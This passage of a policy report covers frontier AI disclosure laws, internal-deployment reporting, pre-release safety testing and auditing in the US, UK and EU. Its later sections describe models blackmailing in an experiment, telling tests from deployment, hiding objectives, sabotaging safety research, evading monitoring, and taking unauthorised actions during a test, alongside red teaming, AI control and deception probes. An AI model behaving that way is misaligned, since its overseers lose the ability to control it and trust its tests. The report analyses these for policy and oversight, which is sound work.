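The basic list includes almost no information about danger, and a smaller frontier developer could complete it without running any safety tests. The summaries from large developers are more useful, but neither statute specifies how much detail about the tests they must include. A developer could report that its model stayed below a threshold without giving readers the information to judge whether the test was hard enough.

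Under the EU's Code, signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks" (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the final text). They can skip the summary for a model that is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer.

The EU requires developers to disclose more about training data than SB 53 or the RAISE Act does. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the AI Act's main rule on general-purpose models, obliges developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. Open-source developers must publish this summary too, although the act exempts them from some other paperwork. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence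 Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013. According to CalMatters, developers must post documentation online from January 2026 for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that this documentation covers the sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or AI-generated material.

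### Files for regulators

The EU's model report is much fuller than its American counterpart. A developer that has signed the Code must give the AI Office:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all relevant test results, an account of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
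- a description of its safeguards, their limitations, and how its security measures meet their goal;
- a description of how the model should behave, including its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins;
- an outline of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The samples let officials check whether the developer scored its tests sensibly. Officials also know in advance, from the stated conditions, what evidence should reopen the decision to release.

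Developers must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. The office can allow a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the developer files an interim report with its justification without delay. Developers must update the report if something seriously undermines that justification, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models.

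Developers of less powerful general-purpose models do not file this report. They keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and hand it over when the AI Office asks. National authorities can have the AI Office request it for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that has not signed the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its legal duties.

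The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office's powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model to evaluate it, and ordering corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

From 2027, New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its contact people and its main owners, which for a private company means anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, but it need not describe any model. However, the New York office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation,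 a general power that SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services.

### False or misleading statements

In both states, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. The rule extends beyond the required documents, so on a plain reading it also covers interviews and press releases. Developers have a defence if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The civil penalties in both statutes apply only to large developers, so the rule has little force against smaller ones.

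Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

### Companies that build on a model, and users

A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model inherits weaknesses it may be unable to find by itself. The AI Act therefore requires the developer to give such companies enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. *Annex XII* of the act lists the minimum information required, starting with a general description of the model. Under the Code, the developer must also answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional, though it may protect trade secrets.

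Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption is generous, since a company cannot learn how a developer tested a model by downloading its weights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no equivalent duty for any model, so American companies depend on contracts and whatever the developer publishes.

Users receive only a notice. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, that deepfakes carry a label, and that AI-made content carry machine-readable marks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The companies providing AI systems add the marks, while deployers label deepfakes and certain AI-written text (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so there is little experience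 yet of how well they work.

Some critics doubt that labels protect people from manipulation. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Joe McNamee of the research group EU DisinfoLab argues that a fake image is often dangerous because it works as propaganda, and that this effect can persist after viewers learn that AI made it. A label also doesn't tell viewers whether the content is true. Labels do have the narrower benefit of helping people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human adviser. The duty to identify a chatbot does not apply where the use of AI is obvious.

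### Models that only the developer uses

Developers usually use their newest models inside the company before anyone else can, which is called internal deployment. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. An early version of Mythos was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it.

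A model can do serious damage during this period of internal use. Employees may give it access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and some use versions without the safeguards that customers get. Delaney and colleagues warn that the model might act against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging safety research or corrupting the data that will train its successor, or that an employee might steal the weights or use the model in an attack. The period could also grow longer, because a developer has a commercial reason to keep a model that speeds up AI research away from its competitors.

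The law requires developers to disclose little about their internal use of AI models. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. New York also requires summaries, but a developer there needs the regulator's agreement to change the schedule. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records laws.

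These laws require a summary of "any assessment" but do not list what an assessment must contain, so they demand less than the reports on safeguards and remaining risks that Delaney and colleagues describe. Developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and manage the risks of internal use, but they can decide how thorough their assessments are.

The EU's position is less clear. The model report must cover the developer's own use of the model, including its use in building or testing other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, so a model used only inside the company might never have a report, even if it is the company's most capable model.

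### Proposals for internal-use reports

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use internally. It would examine whether the model or a malicious employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. For the model, evidence about means includes its skill at hacking and at hiding its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes tests in which it appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against the developer. Evidence about opportunity includes its permissions and the results of attempts to evade the company's monitoring.

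They expect that arguments based on a model's lack of ability will fail first as models improve. Arguments about motive would then matter most, but these are also hard to support because a model may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

Under the proposal, a developer would decide whether a new internal system poses more risk than anything it has released. The system might do so because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. If it does pose more risk and also weakens the existing safety case, the developer would send the regulator an update within 14 days. Otherwise, the regular three-monthly report would be enough. Each report would include the best arguments against its conclusion. Details about defences against employees would go in a confidential annex, because a thief could use them.

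The proposal is weaker in what it requires of the safety case, which would need to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. If public models become more dangerous, an internal model could pass this test without becoming any safer.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They would apply it to any model that does sensitive work for its developer, even if the public can also use that model. Four questions have priority:

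- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the systems that train frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Developers would answer every 90 days or after a significant change, whichever came first. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. The question about human review is especially useful because the answer is a number. A regulator would learn more from a fall from 80 percent to 20 percent within a year than from several pages about the company's commitment to oversight.

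However, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. They point out that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, so such checks are practical.

### How much developers disclose

Two studies measure what companies publish, one for safety frameworks and one for transparency in general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. The researchers recorded a score, quotations and their reasoning for each company and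 criterion, so that others could check their judgement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown dangers, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Plans for a model that escapes its developer's control mostly described research still to be done. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

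Stelling and colleagues assessed whether each document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Their standard is also demanding because it comes from much older industries. The scores therefore do not show that the companies are careless. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would score 54 percent, three times the median, which means that much of the weakness is a matter of choice. The scores predate the rewritten frameworks of 2026.

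The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments from one version to the next without a clear explanation, and that outsiders struggled to tell this from a sensible revision. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify each material change, which should make the difference easier to see.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of subjects, from training data to a model's effects on society. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41. IBM received 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

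Most companies published test results, but they often explained too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and added four companies, including the two lowest scorers. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell from 74 to 30 percent, and companies that prepare a report tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

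According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives. If that is right, legal duties could make a large difference to the companies that disclose least. The Index can't yet show whether they do, because the EU act's duties on models had begun only in August 2025. Companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than the rest, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

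### Does disclosure make developers accountable?

Some of the people who measure transparency also doubt that it is enough. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the Index, also co-wrote the article on training data by Shen and colleagues, subtitled *Three Disclosure Fallacies*. The article identifies three gaps between requiring disclosure and achieving anything by it.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. She can't find out from a summary stating that the data included copyrighted books. She needs a way to search the data for her own text, which neither AB 2013 nor the EU's public summary provides.

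The enforcement gap arises because regulators struggle to check what developers tell them. A model can learn from a text without reproducing it, so officials who have only the finished model cannot reliably reconstruct its training data. They can test for particular texts only if they know which ones to look for. Shen and colleagues suggest that investigations may have to start with complaints from data workers, vendors or consumers.

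Even an accurate disclosure may not change outcomes, because developers may change nothing and readers may not understand the information or be able to act on it. Shen and colleagues review earlier studies of mandatory disclosure, in which researchers found that most people get little use from it and warned that companies can use it to look accountable while carrying on as before.

Safety documents have the same problems, to different degrees. The basic model report in SB 53 has a wide specification gap because it requires details, such as a list of supported languages, that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The enforcement gap is wider in California than in the EU. California officials receive a summary of internal risks, but SB 53 gives them no power to test the model, while the EU's AI Office can demand access. The outcome gap may be narrower than for consumer labels, because the likely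 readers of a safety framework are regulators, researchers and journalists, who have the time and knowledge to use it.

Charnock and colleagues answer this kind of scepticism by arguing that published frameworks create a written record, which regulators and others can use if a developer's safety claims later prove false or incomplete. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Publication has also helped critics by allowing Stelling and colleagues to score the frameworks and outsiders to object when OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote theirs.

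The reply is convincing when a promise is specific and outsiders can check whether the company kept it. If a company promises outside testing before every release and its model report lists no outside tester, anyone can spot the breach. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The penalty may encourage such wording, since a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

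Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports on internal use. That seems too optimistic. The state summaries are confidential, so journalists and researchers cannot compare them with later events, and the officials who read them depend on the developer for nearly all they know about the model. Reports on internal deployment will be of little use unless someone independent can inspect the models.

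## How are models tested for security before release?

To check a developer's claims about a model, outsiders have to run it and try to make it do harm. Security testing covers three separate exercises. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do for an attacker. Safeguard testing measures how hard it is to get that help from the version customers will use. Tests of the developer's systems check whether someone could break in and steal the model or take control of it. A company can do well on one and badly on another, for example if it builds excellent filters but keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected server.

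### Capabilities, safeguards and the developer's systems

| What testers examine | How they do it | Who does it | What the main frameworks require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Set hacking or biology tasks for a model with few or no safeguards | Developers, CAISSI, AISI | EU: evaluate the model. US states: large developers describe and summarise their own assessments. Executive Order 14409: nothing, but it offers a government cyber test |
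| Safeguards | Try to get harmful help from the version that customers will use | Developers, CAISSI, AISI | EU: adversarial testing. US states: large developers describe how they review their safeguards |
| The developer's own systems | Attack its networks, products and stored weights | Mostly the developer's security staff and firms it hires | EU: adequate cybersecurity. US states: large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights |

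Before testers measure what a model can do, they remove anything that might hide its capabilities. A model's refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether it could write one, and someone who stole the model's weights could train it to stop refusing. Developers therefore often give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

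NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes one team that tests whether models can find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks, both automatically and with human help, and another that tests how well models predict and design biological molecules. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone complete a biological weapon, so evaluators rely on substitutes. In an uplift study, for example, they compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. A high score is good evidence that a model has a capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a more patient tester with better tools might have got more out of the same model.

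Safeguard testing consists mostly of red teaming, in which people act as attackers. CyberScoop reports that Britain's AISI did this with OpenAI between May and August 2025, looking for ways to get the company's models to help with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, its internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for monitoring. With this access, testers can tell whether an attack failed because a filter caught it or because the model didn't know the answer. They can also attack each layer of safeguards separately, which ordinary customers can't do.

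Tests of a developer's systems resemble the break-in exercises that banks and software companies have long commissioned, but AI agents add new weak points. CyberScoop reports another test in which researchers combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a technique that corrupts the information an agent relies on. They took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Such an attack doesn't require the model to provide dangerous knowledge, so neither a capability evaluation nor a jailbreak test would reveal the flaw.

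Realistic tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, AISI gave two models internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order's arrangement for frontier models concerns only capabilities, and only those useful for hacking. Section 3 of the text in the Federal Register sets out the following process:

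1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
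3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

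The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, and the order sets no date for public release. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials find the model alarming. They can advise the developer to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to force a delay, and its final clause disclaims any authority to require licences, preclearance or permits for new models.

The partners' early access may protect the public more than the test does, because it gives them a chance to repair their systems before criminals get an equally capable model. Those repairs would help even if the benchmark measured the model's abilities badly. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes patches.

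Officials completed the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but the White House had not published it as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Much of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who had been briefed on White House meetings on 4 August. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

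Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which no American state law does. But the sentence could refer to government employees, and only the unpublished text could show which is meant.

Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Nolan points out that the officials worry most about open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those companies were never likely to join a voluntary American review, but it could have covered open models made in the United States.

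### One agency with two roles

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts able to catch its mistakes. The government also hasn't published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether it chose them for good reasons.

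On the text alone, this criticism is slightly too strong. Three departments share responsibility for the benchmark and the threshold, and the NSA's director must consult several others before deciding. Still, the director makes the decision, and a developer that thinks the test misjudged its model cannot appeal. The NSA is also part of a national security establishment that wants to use these models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. That interest doesn't necessarily distort the test, but it is a reason for someone else to check it.

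Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before cleared agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and AI companies don't pay them. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would make errors easier to catch. However, the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because they work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA.

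The Congressional Research Service lists other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find a model's dangers. Federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models would also become attractive targets for spies.

### CAISSI's role and capacity

CAISI has tested frontier models for longer than any other American agency, but section 3 of the order does not name it. The centre is involved only through NIST, which the departments must consult.

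The centre began testing models under an earlier name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST disclosed that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

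All of this depends on the companies' consent, and the centre has few resources for it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April lost the job within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. None of the centre's six teams was hiring when NIST updated the careers page on 30 September 2026.

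The centre's independence is also in doubt. It formally reports to the director of NIST, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that political officials could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect closer contact with the president to bring the centre more money and influence. It needs the influence, since NDTV describes it as on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions. But its findings could be less useful to the public if the White House can shape them, and outsiders would have difficulty noticing because the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations.

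### Britain's voluntary tests and Europe's legal duty

AISI has more money than CAISI but no more legal power. It tests models with developers' permission, and it hopes the practices it is developing with them could later inform formal technical standards.

The limits of this arrangement became clear in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models on the 22nd. The White House reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared. AISI can still test a model after its public launch, but without the developer's help it would lack the versions without safeguards that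 make its results so useful. The British government can do little about this, because its access depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and, it appears, of a foreign government.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The developer runs the tests, but the AI Office can demand access to the model and run its own.

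The European duty covers every developer above the threshold, including any that would refuse a voluntary test, but developers design their own tests. In Britain and the United States, government specialists do the testing and can compare models from several companies, but a company or a White House official can end their access at any time. A combination would be better than either, with a legal duty to give access, which the EU already has, and a public institute skilled enough to use it.

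### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. This sounds reassuring, but the arithmetic is less so. Let *p* be the true chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest value of *p* that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

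(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01.

The clean result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent. If customers made a million similar attempts, as many as 10,000 could succeed. The true rate might be far lower, but the test cannot show that. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. To show a rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

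Even the 1 percent limit holds only if each attempt provides new information. Testers often write a few dozen requests and vary the wording. If the 300 attempts are 30 ideas each phrased ten ways, and all ten phrasings of an idea succeed or fail together, the sample size is effectively 30 and the limit rises to almost 10 percent. A clean result is also less informative if the developer adjusted its filters until the model passed the same 300 attempts, because it then shows mainly that the filters can handle those attempts.

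The limit is even less reliable against attackers who adapt, because the calculation treats misuse as a random draw from the same collection of requests that the testers used. A real attacker tries something, studies the refusal and changes the approach. Finding a jailbreak may take hundreds of failed attempts, but the attacker can then reuse and share it, and its success rate may be close to 100 percent. So a model can have a very low average failure rate and still be easy for a determined person to misuse.

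### Can tests of behaviour verify safety?

More trials would not help if a model behaves differently during tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this possibility undermines much of what governments now want from evaluations. Laws and codes increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and cannot contribute to a catastrophe. Behavioural tests record only what a model does in front of the testers, so a model that conceals a harmful objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one.

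Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who put models from several developers in situations where the models' goals conflicted with those of the company they worked for. Some models resorted to blackmail, and the researchers found that these models could distinguish a test from actual deployment. If a model can recognise tests, even three million clean trials would be evidence only of how it behaves when tested.

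Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to measure bias. If a model breaks into a hardened server during a test, for example, testers know that it can. It is harder to show that something is absent, and a decision to release a model usually depends on showing this.

The researchers compare the access needed to verify each framework's claims with the access that independent testers usually get. Each of the seven main frameworks they examine includes at least one claim that testers could not verify. By their rating, better access could close the gap under the EU's Article 55, but the tools now in general use could not close the gap under California's SB 53. These ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 frameworks in their full list against the original legal text. They also overstate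 what SB 53 requires. The statute requires developers to describe and summarise their assessments, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. The researchers are also wrong that SB 53 dropped civil penalties. These mistakes do not undermine their argument about tests, because it depends on what a test can observe and not on the wording of any law.

Defenders of behavioural testing reply that regulators never get proof. Aviation and medical-device authorities accept a structured case built on tests and probabilities, and AI regulators could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft fail in well-understood ways, within limits set by physics. An aircraft also can't recognise a test and change its behaviour, as a model might. The comparison still partly holds, because testers can make their scenarios harder to recognise and compare the results with the model's behaviour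 in ordinary use.

Other researchers propose an approach called AI control, which avoids the question of motive. The developer assumes that the model may be working against the company, then limits its permissions and monitors its actions so that it could do little damage. Testers can check these safeguards by instructing a model to attack them. Control seems the most practical approach for models inside a company, but it protects people only while the safeguards hold, and it offers no protection once someone steals the model's weights.

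Seth and Sankarapu propose adding tests of what happens inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical tool that uses the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. In one study they cite, such probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. A second method alters parts of the internal activity to see which parts cause a behaviour, and a third compares the model before and after safety training. An independent tester would repeat all three inside a secure computing environment, so the developer would not have to hand over the model's weights.

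The probe results are impressive, but the probe would be less useful in practice than they suggest. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, a probe with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten honest answers for each deceptive one it caught. A developer could also train a model just to score well on the probe, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. They consider parts of their method feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the very large models that most concern governments. Their simplest recommendation, that legal texts should separate claims that tests can support from claims that they cannot, is the most useful one for now.

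### Testing against speed

Thorough tests take time, and developers release models quickly. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, a company that submitted every model for a 30-day review would have an average of about 2.4 models under review at a time.

If reviews can overlap, a review period of up to 30 days delays each model but need not reduce the number a company releases. The main constraint is the number of testers. CAISI completed about 40 evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. If all five companies with agreements released models at Google's autumn pace, they would produce about twelve a month. This is an upper estimate, since not every model would qualify for review, but a centre with $10 million and no open positions could not come close to reviewing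 that many.

A 30-day delay also makes customers wait for a better product and defenders outside the group of trusted partners wait for a better tool. A competitor that declines to take part can use the month to gain customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes American developers as racing each other and increasingly capable open models from China. Still, a month's delay is small compared with the harm that a major cyberattack could do. OpenAI itself took 27 days to release GPT-6 Astra after its first warning about the model.

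The timing of the test also matters. Officials reportedly want to test a nearly finished model, which gives results that apply to the product customers will receive. But if testers find a serious fault at that stage, the developer has only weeks to fix it before the planned launch. Testing an earlier version leaves more time, although later training may add capabilities that the testers never saw. Testing twice would solve this, but it would add work for testers, who are already too few.

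Evaluators could save effort by giving a full review only to models that are clearly more capable than those already tested. An automated benchmark could sort new models within days, and CAISSI's frontier assessment team already builds tools for large evaluations with a quick turnaround. But a model with an unremarkable score could have a new and dangerous skill that the benchmark doesn't measure, so a random selection of the lower-scoring models could receive the full review too.

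### What happens when a test finds a problem?

In most cases the developer fixes the problem, tests again and decides for itself whether to release. NIST describes its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and neither CAISI nor AISI can order a company to do more. No state framework lets an official block a model for failing a safety test.

The federal government has nevertheless influenced releases. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a Next Web article citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic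 and OpenAI later needed government approval for their lists of early users. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this.

The government used a legal order with Anthropic. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence to make the models available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards to reach their full hacking capabilities. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

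On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The second letter mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter gives no details. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Public access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

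The executive order's disclaimer did not prevent any of this, because it applies only to section 3 of the order and leaves older laws untouched. It is much less certain whether export law allows what the department did. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power yet. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to cancel the directive.

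Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the emerging system a "de facto licensing regime", Nolan reports. The phrase exaggerates what the executive order does, but it fits the position of a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight and so has a strong reason to volunteer. The company doesn't know what score would get its model into trouble, because the threshold is classified and officials share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

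Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The June directive met none of these conditions well. The government did not publish the letter, the legal grounds were new, and outsiders could not examine the technical evidence. The directive did show that officials can act within days when they consider a danger urgent, and any statute would need to let them act as quickly.

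The EU has a clearer legal power under the AI Act, which allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so customers may already have it by the time the Commission uses this power.

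## Who checks what developers say about themselves?

A safety framework is largely a set of promises about what people at the company will do, such as testing each model before release or restricting access to its weights. Running the model can't show whether the company kept these promises, so someone has to examine the company itself. In the United States, only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited in this way, and the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028. Until then, checking depends on evaluators the companies invite in and employees willing to speak up.

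### Testing a model and auditing a company

A tester finds out what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, such as a statute or the company's own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework that two outside groups will attack a model's filters before release. A tester would attack the filters, while an auditor would ask for the contracts with the two groups, the dates of their work, their findings, and a record of how executives used those findings when they approved the release. The two checks can reach different results, because the filters may be poor even if the company kept its promise, or happen to work even if it didn't.

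Testers and auditors need different access. A tester needs the model, preferably with its safeguards removed. An auditor needs internal records, unredacted versions of published documents, and interviews with the staff who did the work, since records may leave out what went wrong. If a developer's promise concerns internal deployment, outsiders also need access to unreleased models and the systems that monitor them. For example, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

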